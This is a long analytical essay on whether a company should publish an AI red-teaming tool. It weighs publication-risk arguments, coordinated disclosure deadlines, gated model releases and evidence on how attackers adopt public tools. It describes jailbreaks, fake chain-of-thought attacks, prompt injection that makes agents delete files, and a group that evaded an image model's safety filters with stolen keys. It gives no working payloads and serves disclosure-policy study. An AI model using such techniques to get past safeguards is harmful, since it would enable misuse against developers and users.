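Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse would often be harder to fix than software flaws because it exploits people's habits. Their example is a gang that used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. No company can release a patch that stops people from trusting a familiar voice. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it would have to run on everyone's calls, and criminals could train their own systems to evade it. They tentatively concluded that publishing would do more harm than good to security in a significant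 fraction of cases, and more often in AI than in computer security.

The paper is about people who use AI to attack society, whereas tools like Larkfield's are for attacking AI. OpenAI can retrain a model on its own servers and give every user the new version, which looks more like patching a website than changing how people answer the telephone. So the paper's argument is weaker for a jailbreak that a developer can train its model to refuse. It applies better to open-weight models, which nobody can update once people have downloaded them, and to prompt injection, if OpenAI is right that nobody will ever fully solve it.

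Shevlane and Dafoe chose to consider only deliberate misuse and to leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and outsiders being able to see what laboratories are doing. Because of those benefits, a publication could be worthwhile even if it made security slightly worse.

Several researchers had already made the opposite case, and Shevlane and Dafoe tried to answer them:

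- Rowan Zellers, whose team at the University of Washington built a model called Grover to write fake news, argued that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat.
- Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay on the ground that such models weren't dangerous. Socher later accepted that they were, but thought that this made openness more important, because researchers need the tools in order to guard against misuse.
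- Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was futile.

Gokaslan and Cohen had the best evidence because they had done it themselves. But two computer scientists at a leading university are much more capable than most people who might want to misuse a model. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that a publisher should consider everyone who might do harm, not just the most capable. They also rejected the excuse that another researcher will soon publish the same thing, and suggested that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Under that rule, Larkfield's reviewers could still consider how easily attackers could rebuild the tool, but not how likely a competitor is to release one next month.

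The GPT-Red case gives some support to both sides. Academics independently discovered the fake chain-of-thought attack at about the same time, so OpenAI could not have kept that idea secret for long. But their discovery did not give them a system that invents new attacks for each target, which is the part OpenAI withheld.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), published three years after Shevlane and Dafoe's paper, applied their argument to the most powerful general-purpose models. It tentatively agreed that openness favours attackers more in AI than in ordinary software, but warned that too many factors affect the balance for anyone to predict it reliably. That is a reason for caution about a new kind of tool, but it gives a reviewer little help in deciding whether to release a particular one.

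### Releasing some parts and keeping others

A company can release some parts of a project and withhold others. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a scientific idea is most useful to skilled people who hadn't quite thought of it, code is most useful to less skilled people, and a trained model is most useful to those who couldn't afford to train one. By this reasoning, Larkfield could withhold its attacker model but publish the description of its jailbreak method, because the people able to exploit the method might soon have discovered it anyway.

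Releasing a paper without code, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, or a framework without payloads holds back people who lack the skill or money to rebuild what is missing, whatever their intentions. A professional criminal can write new attacks for Larkfield's empty framework, while a small company with no security staff may download it and find nothing to run. These forms of release work best when most of the likely attackers are amateurs and most of the defenders are experts.

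Parts that look defensive can also help attackers. Grover's developers built a detector for its fake articles and found that discarding the articles it caught left ones that were harder to detect. Larkfield's framework includes a model that scores whether an attack succeeded. If the company also uses that model to protect its chatbot, releasing the model would let attackers practise against it until they could get past it.

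OpenAI delayed publication of the resignation-letter attack until a fix was in place. A delay like this still gives everybody the same material eventually, and it protects only the products that somebody is fixing. If Larkfield waited until its own chatbot was safe and then released everything, its competitors' customers would be no better off than if it had published on the first day.

With gated release, a company tries to select people by who they are instead of what they can do. It has to decide whom to trust, verify their identities and hope that none of them leaks the material.

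### OpenAI's request to academics

OpenAI has also asked people outside the company to hold something back. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI agents could break into ordinary software through flaws that were already public but not yet patched everywhere. They gave the agents descriptions of 15 such flaws. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87% of them in at least one of five attempts, and 40% of its attempts succeeded overall. The nine other models they tested exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only 7%.

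The published paper describes the agent but omits its prompt, the instructions that told GPT-4 how to carry out the attack. According to the ethics statement, OpenAI had asked the researchers not to release their prompts publicly, so the researchers offered them on request. This is evidence that a company tried to influence the release of attack material, but it isn't release review, because the researchers didn't work for OpenAI and their agent attacked ordinary software, not AI systems.

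Fang and colleagues might well have withheld the prompt even if OpenAI had not asked them to. They also gave ethical reasons for withholding it, and they had done the same in earlier work.

Withholding the prompt probably did defenders little harm, since companies could fix these flaws by installing the available patches. But it made the results harder for other researchers to check, because they had to ask for the prompt first. It also may not have held attackers back for long. The agent had only 91 lines of code and used a publicly available framework, and the missing prompt was about a page and a half long. Most of the agent's ability came from GPT-4, which OpenAI controlled. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that in a follow-up study, teams of agents exploited flaws that nobody had yet made public.

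### Project Glasswing

The largest gated release so far was of a model, not attack code. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and says that more than 40 other organisations also had access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

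Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers to give defenders time. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, supported the restriction on the day of the launch in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Willison noted that the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and expected other models to catch up soon. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months.

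The partners soon found flaws faster than people could deal with them. Anthropic wrote that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck, so giving the model to more people wouldn't by itself have made software safer at the same rate. This is a good argument for restricting access in the early months. It is less persuasive for Larkfield's tool if other developers could respond to its results simply by retraining their models.

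In June, Anthropic added about 150 partner organisations in more than 15 countries, all of which had to meet its security requirements. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration access, but it makes small companies wait longest, and Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will eventually need such tools.

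Small companies benefit indirectly from Glasswing, because when a partner fixes a flaw in a widely used operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer. But training GPT-5.6 to resist GPT-Red's attacks doesn't protect people who use another developer's model. If Larkfield kept its tool private, its position would be much closer to OpenAI's than to that of Anthropic's partners.

One part of Glasswing does resemble a release of attack code. Anthropic had built tools to help its partners find flaws faster, and in June it began giving those tools to trusted security teams on request. The tools examine ordinary software, not AI models, but Anthropic's decision is similar to the one Larkfield faces.

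Anthropic later found a way to sell such a model more widely. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* reports that in September 2026 the company made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available but reserved Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted organisations. Anthropic describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Fable declines risky security requests or passes them to other models, while Mythos is more permissive.

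Larkfield could keep the attacker model on its own servers and let customers use it from there. A customer would have to prove that she owns the chatbot she wants to test, and Larkfield could watch for misuse and close her account. It couldn't enforce such limits on code that people download, because they could delete any safeguard it contained. Hosting the model would also give small companies a tool they couldn't afford to run themselves. Larkfield would have to pay for the computers and for staff to check applicants, so it would probably want to charge for the service. The reviewers would then have to decide whether the purpose of the arrangement was to protect the public or to launch a product.

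## Whether the disclosure rules of software security fit attacks on AI models

Larkfield's file of 2,000 prompts is evidence of weaknesses in its competitors' chatbots that the competitors may not know about. Before the reviewers publish anything, somebody has to decide whether to warn those companies and how long to give them. People who find flaws in ordinary software have faced this decision for decades, and most now use coordinated disclosure with a deadline. The best-known version comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software.

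### How software security arrived at deadlines

In the 1980s, people who found a security flaw usually told only the software's maker or a few trusted experts. The maker had little reason to hurry, because customers didn't know anything was wrong. Some researchers lost patience and turned to full disclosure, which means publishing all the details of a flaw immediately. Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993, gave them a place to do it. Makers could no longer ignore a flaw, but attackers learned the details on the same day.

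Coordinated disclosure was a compromise. In its original form, the person who found a flaw told the software's maker privately, and the maker chose when to publish it. Google's researchers worked this way for over a decade. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took more than six months, and some never arrived. Meanwhile, attackers were independently finding many of the same flaws.

A disclosure deadline prevents a software maker from choosing when a flaw is made public. The CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for flaw reports at Carnegie Mellon University, adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000. Google's Project Zero chose 90 days when it was set up in 2014, and it soon published flaws that Apple and Microsoft hadn't yet fixed. After the dispute that followed, Google added a 14-day grace period for makers with a fix on the way, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero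 Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). Project Zero also gives users 30 days to install a fix before it publishes the details, under a policy announced by the team's Willis (2021).

The table applies Project Zero's *90+30 policy* to some typical cases, counting from the day the team tells the maker.

| What happens | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| The maker releases a fix on day 47 | Day 77 |
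| The maker gets a grace period and releases a fix on day 100 | Day 120 |
| The maker has no fix by day 90 and none due within 14 days | Day 90 |
| Attackers are already using the flaw, and the maker releases a fix on day 5 | Day 35 |
| Attackers are already using the flaw, and the maker has no fix by day 7 and no grace period | Day 7 |

By July 2025, Google's Project Zero had set a deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them without a fix. One vendor now responds 40% faster than it did seven years earlier. These are the team's own figures, and Project Zero concedes that some companies fix the flaws it reports ahead of those reported without a deadline. Larkfield is much less well known than Google, so it shouldn't expect companies to give its reports the same priority.

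In July 2025 the team began a trial of earlier notice. About a week after reporting a flaw, it now publishes the maker's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). This is meant to help companies that build other companies' components into their own products. A chip designer may finish a fix months before phone makers pass it on, and phone makers can't ask for a fix they don't know about.

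The trial was still running in November 2026. The fixes listed in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* had taken between zero and 101 days. Six reports had passed their deadline without a fix, and five of those concerned Google's own Android software and Pixel phones. For most of the fixed flaws, the team couldn't say when the fix first reached a user's device.

### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

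A disclosure deadline doesn't settle whether anyone may host working attack code once a flaw is public. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, faced this question in March 2021. Microsoft had just released patches for serious flaws in Exchange, its email server software, and attackers were breaking into unpatched servers. When the researcher Nguyen Jang posted code for exploiting the flaws, GitHub removed it within hours. Other researchers objected that GitHub hosted much attack code for other companies' products and seemed to be protecting its owner. Defenders of the removal pointed out that tens of thousands of servers were still unpatched.

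GitHub put new rules out for comment and adopted them in June. In *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research*, it explicitly permits dual-use security tools and research on exploits, and promises to "assume positive intention". GitHub kept the power to act when people use the site in direct support of an unlawful attack that causes technical harm, which it defined as overuse of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or data loss. Users can appeal removals.

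Those rules would clearly allow Larkfield's framework and the code for its one method, and would probably allow its jailbreak prompts too. A chatbot that explains how to make a poison causes none of the harms on GitHub's list, even if hundreds of people are using the same prompt at the time. A prompt injection that makes agents delete their users' files is much closer to what the rule was meant to prevent. Larkfield's reviewers therefore can't count on the hosting site to correct a bad decision, particularly about jailbreaks.

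### What happens after someone reports a jailbreak

Suppose Larkfield reports its method to a competitor as if it were a software flaw. The competitor may reply that it isn't one.

Developers tend to decide whether the disclosure rules of software security fit an attack by looking at what the attack does. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in 2023, it excluded jailbreaks and directed people who found them to a feedback form, although it later paid for some about biological weapons. Microsoft's bounty for Bing's AI features, launched the same year, excluded prompt injections with no security effect on anyone except the attacker. Microsoft made a similar distinction when it closed Shane Jones's report about DALL-E 3. Google's AI bounty of October 2025 covered attacks that steal a user's data, but left jailbreaks to the feedback button in each product. Anthropic has been more welcoming of jailbreak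 research, and since 2024 it has paid selected researchers to look for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden subjects at once.

When a maker declines to fix something, Project Zero's rule is to publish the details and treat the report as an ordinary bug. It finds this encourages companies to assess reports carefully. Under that rule, Larkfield could publish its jailbreak as soon as a competitor replied that harmful text wasn't a security matter. But the jailbreak would still work, and the people it harmed might never have used the competitor's chatbot.

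If the competitor does accept the report, the two companies may disagree about what counts as a fix. A programmer can often repair ordinary software by changing a few lines, and anyone can then check that the old attack fails. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) compare the red teaming of AI with that of other computer systems in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, and point out that many of the best-known AI weaknesses have no known fix. For over a decade, researchers have studied images altered to fool image-recognition systems, and they have made little progress toward a fix.

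A chatbot's developer can block a particular prompt or train the model to resist a kind of attack, but training usually makes an attack succeed less often without stopping it completely. For example, some fake chain-of-thought attacks still worked on GPT-5.6 Sol after its training against GPT-Red. On day 90, the competitor could say it had fixed such a flaw and Larkfield could say it hadn't, both in good faith. They would need to agree at the start on a test, for example that no more than one in a hundred new variants of the attack may succeed.

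Sinha and colleagues suggest borrowing a distinction from software security, which catalogues kinds of weakness separately from individual flaws. A deadline could then apply to each working attack while the general weakness remained unfixed, perhaps for years. They also suggest that unpatchable flaws may need longer deadlines, for which there is some precedent in hardware. Project Zero waited 216 days before publishing Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws, and Sinha and colleagues class Spectre as generally unpatchable. The extra months gave the industry time to prepare partial defences. If a developer has no partial defence to prepare, a longer deadline only delays the problem.

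Developers of hosted models can get a fix to users faster than most software makers can, because users have nothing to install. A 30-day wait for installation would therefore do little good. Attackers also learn less from the fix. Project Zero publishes details fairly soon after a patch partly because attackers study the patch and work out the flaw anyway. When a hosted model is retrained, attackers have no patch to study and have to probe the model instead.

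Open-weight models are the opposite case, because downloaded copies keep the weakness and no disclosure deadline would be long enough for every copy to be fixed. Companies that built products on the model can add a filter or switch to a corrected version if they hear about the problem. Early notices like Project Zero's might help these companies, which are in the same position as a phone maker waiting for a fix from the chip designer.

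### Telling everyone whose model has the same weakness

A report to a single company isn't enough, because one developer's retraining doesn't protect another's model. Sinha and colleagues give an example in which researchers found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT and told OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Google DeepMind's own scientists had helped to publish the research in 2023, after giving OpenAI 90 days' notice, so someone at Google presumably knew about the weakness.

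Longpre and colleagues, who had earlier proposed safe harbours for researchers, tried to solve this problem in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, and disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs and legally protect people who report flaws. They also wanted a coordination centre that would pass each report to every developer whose model might be affected.

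Sinha and colleagues argue against separate centres for AI. Attackers go for the weakest part of a system, whether that is the model or the software around it, so in their view the existing institutions should learn to handle both. The argument is persuasive for prompt injection, which often combines a model's mistake with carelessly designed software, such as an agent that can send emails without asking for approval. It is weaker for a jailbreak that only produces dangerous text, because a centre whose staff are used to assessing broken code may not be able to judge how dangerous the text is. Larkfield has little reason to care who runs the centre as long as someone at each competitor reads the report.

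A more serious objection to any centre for AI flaws is that it would share every report by design. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties, even affected ones, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent choices about whom to include.

### PHP2Shell

Flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, severely strained this kind of sharing in October 2026. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run code on a site's server.

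In 2024, a PHP Foundation contractor found the first signs of a flaw in PHP while fixing something else, according to the foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Every repair the security team considered had serious drawbacks. The team decided by consensus, couldn't agree on a repair and knew of no way to exploit the flaw, so work repeatedly stalled. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, blames long-standing technical debt. Because someone inside the project found the flaw, no outside finder had set a deadline.

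On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause on the same day. This suggests that a flaw might not stay secret for 90 days. The overlap may not be pure coincidence, though, because Calif was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme.

The foundation now treated the repair as its top priority. The plan was to get fixes to the biggest web hosts before releasing them to the public (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). In its advance notice, the team gave no details of the flaws and reserved the right to release the fixes sooner if any details leaked (quoted in Redmond, 2026, *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*).

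The flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online on 20 October. That was two days before the target date according to the PHP Foundation, but one day before according to Poireault (2026) in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. PHP released the patches on 21 October. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), website operators then spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to check that it had worked.

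The leak can't explain the first attack, because Amazon had recorded an attempt on 17 October. Whittaker thinks some highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

Many people feared that attackers with AI tools would now move faster than the people installing patches. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported mass activity soon after the release. But by 26 October, attackers were known to have broken into little besides a researcher's decoy servers, and SC Media UK ran the headline *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Both reports can be true if most of the activity was scans and failed attempts. Whittaker, who had expected a wave of break-ins, concluded that coordinated disclosure had largely worked, but that it was also lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit.

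According to Sanabria, a security practitioner, none of the publicly available exploits seemed to work in the second week. Calif and another firm, Trail of Bits, apparently had working exploits but hadn't released them. Sanabria expected somebody to reproduce them eventually, and warned that public code is a poor guide to what criminals have in private.

On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network linked to the US government. If the report is right, a capable group succeeded where the people posting public exploits had failed. This is roughly what one would expect from Shevlane and Dafoe's argument.

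Another PHP flaw became public two days after the patches, and PHP was still preparing the fix on 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described a way to reopen the route that the October patches had closed. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted.

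The most useful detail for Larkfield is that the leaked catalogue numbers gave attackers a reason to hurry but didn't show them what to do. A leaked jailbreak prompt would show them exactly what to do, and most of them could use it within a minute. Larkfield should therefore send each competitor only the prompts that worked on that competitor's chatbot, along with a description of the method. Larkfield has an advantage over PHP because a handful of companies run most of the popular hosted chatbots, so far fewer people need to know the secret.

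### A flaw can have a deadline, but a tool can't

Disclosure deadlines assume one flaw, a maker who can fix it and a date by which it should be fixed. Larkfield's attacker model doesn't fit these assumptions because it finds new attacks on many companies' products, including products that don't exist yet. Even if Larkfield held the model back for 90 days and every competitor fixed everything it had found by then, the model could find a new attack the day after its release.

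Project Zero publishes attack code, but its reasons don't transfer easily to attacks on AI models. It releases working demonstrations of the flaws it reports so that defenders can check their fixes and learn to detect attacks. It argues that this rarely helps attackers much, because each demonstration usually covers only one part of an attack and takes substantial work to turn into a usable weapon. That is true of many software exploits, but not of Larkfield's prompts, which are complete attacks, and it is even less true of a model that writes more of them.

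Software security has a separate, much more permissive tradition for tools. Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits, and Kali Linux, an operating system packed with attack tools, have been free to download for years. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that criminals misuse such tools but conclude that sharing them consistently favours defenders, who can find weaknesses efficiently and repeat the tests. They complain that AI red teams have nothing comparable, since much of what is available is unmaintained research code. They want AI red teams to publish their tools with built-in logging and safety controls, though anyone who downloads a tool can remove the controls.

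They argue that public tools favour defenders by making it easier to patch flaws before a product goes into use. This argument is weaker for AI because, as they warn in the same paper, many AI flaws can't be patched. A defender who finds an old flaw with Metasploit can install the update that evening, but one who learns from Larkfield's tool that her agent follows hidden instructions may have to take away its access to email. She is still better off knowing, but how much she gains depends on whether she can redesign the product, and a small company that bought the agent from someone else may not be able to.

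Tools also produce far more reports than a person does. The PHP Foundation reported that the PHP security team had published 15 flaws since 1 July and dealt with over 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The team uses AI to group reports with the same cause, but a person makes every decision. If Larkfield sent a competitor several hundred prompts as separate reports, each with its own 90-day deadline, the competitor's staff would probably give up before they found the important ones. Larkfield should sort the prompts itself and send one report for each kind of attack.

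### The software rules applied to Larkfield's folder

Some of Project Zero's rules would work for a single jailbreak with small changes. Few of them make sense for the tool.

| Software rule | For one jailbreak or prompt injection | For the attack tool or attacker model |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the maker privately first | Carries over, but Larkfield must tell every developer whose model fails | Larkfield can report what the tool has found, but not what it will find |
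| Announce within a week that a report exists | Carries over easily, since nobody is surprised that a chatbot has a jailbreak | Larkfield could announce that the tool exists and who may use it |
| Publish after 90 days, fixed or not | Needs an agreed test of "fixed", and a separate decision about downloaded models | No equivalent |
| Give users 30 days to install the fix | Unnecessary for most hosted models and never long enough for downloaded ones | No equivalent |
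| Shorten the deadline to 7 days if attackers are already using the flaw | Carries over, because a developer can block known prompts quickly | No equivalent, though attackers' use of a similar tool would weaken the case for withholding this one |
| Publish a working demonstration | Needs changing, because a prompt is a complete attack | Depends on which parts Larkfield releases |

Larkfield could begin by sending its reports to the competitors. The lawyers would want to read the reports before they were sent, because the tests probably broke the competitors' terms of service. After 90 days Larkfield could publish the description of the method, and the code too if the hosted chatbots passed the agreed test. If popular open-weight models still failed the test, the reviewers would have to decide whether the companies using those models would gain more from running the code than attackers would.

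The company would have to invent a rule for the attacker model. It could require the reviewers to reconsider their decision on a set date, perhaps six months away, and give their reasons in writing. They might well refuse again, but there would at least be a dated record of who refused. PHP's security team had no such date in 2024, and its repair sat unfinished until two outside teams found the flaw on the same day.

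## Whether attackers use published attack tools

If Larkfield publishes its tool, attackers may ignore it because they already have something better or prefer private code that no defender has studied. The strongest evidence on what attackers do with published code comes from ordinary software, because security companies have recorded attacks on it for years and can compare the dates of those attacks with the code's publication dates.

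### Exploit code and attacks on ordinary software

*Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (Cyentia Institute, 2021) covers the 59,695 software flaws added to the main public catalogue from 2017 to 2020. The security company Kenna commissioned the study and supplied repair records from nearly 500 organisations with a combined total of about 13 million computers and other assets. Kenna also supplied records of attacks, as did Fortinet, whose security devices are on many networks.

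Public exploit code, which demonstrates or carries out an attack on a flaw, existed for 6.5% of the flaws. There were recorded attacks on 3.7%, and 1.3% had both. Attackers targeted about one in five of the flaws with public code, but only about one in forty of the others. They didn't depend on public code, though, since about two thirds of the flaws they attacked had none that Kenna knew of.

The analysts then compared flaws whose exploit code came out before the maker's patch with those whose code came out afterwards. When the code came first, attacks happened 98 days earlier on average, with a median of 90. The institute's previous volume had put the average at 47 days. The gap widens over time and the later study followed the flaws for longer, so the higher figure doesn't mean that early publication had become twice as dangerous.

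The institute tested three explanations for the gap. The first was that early code pushes people to repair their systems sooner, which would favour publishing it. But repairs in the first year took 63 days on average when the code came before the patch, and 53 days when the patch came first. Organisations took 112 days to repair half of the affected systems in the first case and 97 days in the second. Some of this difference may be time spent waiting for a patch, because the analysts counted from when the flaw entered the catalogue.

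The second explanation was that early code only helps defenders notice attacks sooner, by helping them write signatures, the patterns security devices use to recognise an attack. But signatures tended to appear later when the code came out before the patch. That left the third explanation, that attackers start earlier because the code helps them.

Among the flaws that attackers used, those with public code were also associated with nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations. For flaws that let an attacker run commands on a remote computer, the ratio was nearly 30.

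Kenna had a financial interest in these results because it sells software that tells customers which flaws to repair first, partly by tracking exploit code. The study is also observational. A serious flaw in a popular email server will attract both researchers who write code for it and criminals who would have attacked it anyway, and some researchers write code because attacks have already begun. Comparing only the flaws that allow remote commands partly solves this problem, but those flaws still differ in how many people run the affected software. The institute writes that it ruled out every other explanation for the 98 days, but it tested only three, and the attractiveness of the flaw wasn't one of them.

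The activity figures count attempted attacks, whether or not they succeed. *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* explains that a sensor can detect an attack on software that the target doesn't have. Fifteen times the activity could therefore mean far less than fifteen times the damage.

The results give a company good reason to wait for a patch before it publishes exploit code. In the earlier volume, which covered 473 exploited flaws from 2019, attackers had the advantage for about nine of the fifteen months studied. When the exploit code came out before the patch, they had the advantage for twelve months. The institute recommended leaving more time between the release of a patch and the release of exploit code, and it praised Project Zero for adding a 30-day wait.

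The case for keeping code secret permanently is much weaker. In one passage the Cyentia Institute suggested that publishing exploit code at all may help attackers more than defenders, but this rests mainly on comparing flaws with and without code, the comparison most affected by how attractive a flaw is. The analysts also measured only whether early code sped up repair and detection, not what defenders gain later from running it, such as finding out that a patch hasn't worked.

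This supports Larkfield holding back the code for its one method until the competitors have retrained their hosted chatbots. Waiting helps less with open-weight models, because copies that people have already downloaded stay unpatched.

### Which open-source tools attackers adopt

Larkfield's framework can run many kinds of attack, so code for a single flaw is a poor comparison. Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, looked at tools of this broader kind in *Advanced Pasta Threat* (2020). People in computer security had argued for years about whether publishing such tools was responsible, but Litvak pointed out that neither side had much evidence.

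Litvak wrote software that turned open-source attack libraries into patterns of compiled code, then searched Intezer's malware collection for those patterns. When a pattern turned up in a sample that analysts had already linked to a hacking group, Litvak added the connection to a public map. Information Security Buzz's *Expert On Malware Gangs Love Open Source Offensive Hacking Tools* (2020) gives the total as 129 tools. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* describes 80 projects that Litvak checked for reused code and 29 more from other companies' reports, which makes 109. The main result, that attackers of every skill level use public tools, holds with either count.

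Attackers most often adopted libraries for hiding code in a computer's memory and programs for controlling a computer remotely. Litvak thought the remote-control programs were popular because they contain everything an attacker needs for the next break-in, and questioned how beneficial such tools are. If the same holds for AI, Larkfield's complete loop, with attacks included, would appeal to more people than any single component.

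Litvak sorted the attackers into three groups. The least skilled copied code without understanding it and often forgot to remove text that gave them away. The more capable ones were mostly criminals, who adapted public tools to save money. The most sophisticated, often working for states, built public code into their own tools or used it sparingly.

One of the sophisticated groups, Turla, had spent two years using Metasploit for the first step of its break-ins. If an attempt failed, the victim found only traces of a program that anybody could have downloaded. Shevlane and Dafoe expected such capable attackers to gain little from publication, but Turla gained anonymity that a private tool couldn't have provided. An attacker who sends a chatbot the prompts from a popular testing tool might get the same benefit, since the chatbot's developer would have trouble telling the attack from a customer's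 security test.

Defenders can use the public code too. Attackers can easily change the text inside a program but find it harder to disguise the compiled code, so Litvak used the open-source libraries to write signatures for malware that contained them. In June 2020 Intezer searched for one of the memory libraries and found many samples from the hacking group Lazarus that almost no security product had detected. *From Defense to Offense* describes how the security company Trend Micro starts earlier, using language models to read the descriptions of public red-team projects and pick out those that criminals might misuse. Staff then examine those projects by hand.

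An AI developer could similarly watch for the prompts in a published collection. This would work less well against Larkfield's attacker model, which writes new prompts for each target. The model also runs on the attacker's own computer, where the developer can't look for its code.

Litvak's map records which tools attackers used, but it can't show what they would have done without them. A criminal who saved a month by copying a remote-control program might otherwise have written one, bought one or given up. Litvak remained ambivalent about publication and told The Daily Swig that nobody had hard data on its benefits.

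Charging for a tool doesn't keep it from attackers either. Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that lets security professionals simulate attacks. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, unauthorised copies became a favourite way for ransomware gangs and state hackers to install malware. In April 2023 Microsoft, the program's owner Fortra and a health-industry group obtained a court order against the computers hosting these copies, and Microsoft is still finding new ones. Larkfield would face the same risk if it let vetted customers download its attacker model.

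### The lawsuit over an image-making tool

The evidence on AI is thinner, and news reports often mix tools that attack AI models with tools that use AI to attack ordinary computers. The best-documented misuse of a tool for attacking AI models is by a group Microsoft calls Storm-2139. In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that people were using stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software, to make forbidden images with DALL-E. It sued ten unnamed people that December. The following February, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four of them, who the company believed lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

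According to Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025), the group used two programs. One gave the user a simple screen for requesting images, tried to stop Microsoft's service from rewriting prompts to make them safer, and showed the user when the service had rejected a prompt. The other sent the requests to Microsoft with a stolen key. Microsoft says the group's customers made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who hadn't consented.

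Anyone could get the first program from an open web page, and its source code was on GitHub. Microsoft alleges that the simple interface let less sophisticated people use stolen keys without writing any code. It also alleges that three of the four named defendants had their own versions of the second program, one of them adapted for Google's cloud service. If so, the software spread much as a reviewer at Larkfield might fear, with a few people adapting the code and many more using the result.

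These are allegations from Microsoft's lawsuit, although the court did let the company seize a website the group relied on. The software was also little use without the stolen keys, because anyone who downloaded it without one would have had to steal or buy a key to access Microsoft's image service.

The case has a more basic limitation as a guide to release review. The people who wrote and supplied the software were, according to Microsoft, part of the scheme, and no employer reviewed the code before it went on GitHub. The case does show that some people want to get around a model's safeguards and will use a ready-made program to do it. It does not show whether they would have used a security team's testing tool, which would have required a valid account and some patience.

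Besides its hacking claims, Microsoft argued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that the defendants had gained access to copyrighted software by getting around its content filters. A competitor could try a similar argument over Larkfield's jailbreaks. Microsoft also identified four people who had used aliases, about two months after it sued, so someone who publishes anonymously may still be identified.

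### Prompts and accounts for sale

Other reports suggest that people who misuse AI models mostly trade prompts and accounts. In June 2026 the security company ZeroFox found people discussing and offering supposed jailbreaks for several Claude models on criminal forums and the messaging service Telegram. According to ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web*, one poster claimed to have extracted and bypassed the hidden instructions of Claude Fable 5 a day after Anthropic released it. ZeroFox calls the jailbreaks "alleged", and their sellers have reason to exaggerate.

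Some sellers package a jailbroken model as a product. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* reports that the security company Cato Networks traced two such products to commercial models from xAI and Mistral. The buyer gets a chatbot that already answers forbidden questions, so they don't need to run an attack on it.

Attackers also work hard to get accounts. Google reported in May 2026 that they were using automated sign-ups, intermediary servers and pools of shared accounts to get around safety restrictions and bans, according to Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling*. The same month, the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from early experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale.

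On this evidence, Larkfield's file of 2,000 working prompts is much closer to what criminals already buy and sell than its testing framework is. The framework measures how often attacks succeed, which matters to someone fixing the model, but a person who wants one forbidden answer needs only one prompt that works.

### HexStrike AI and Villager

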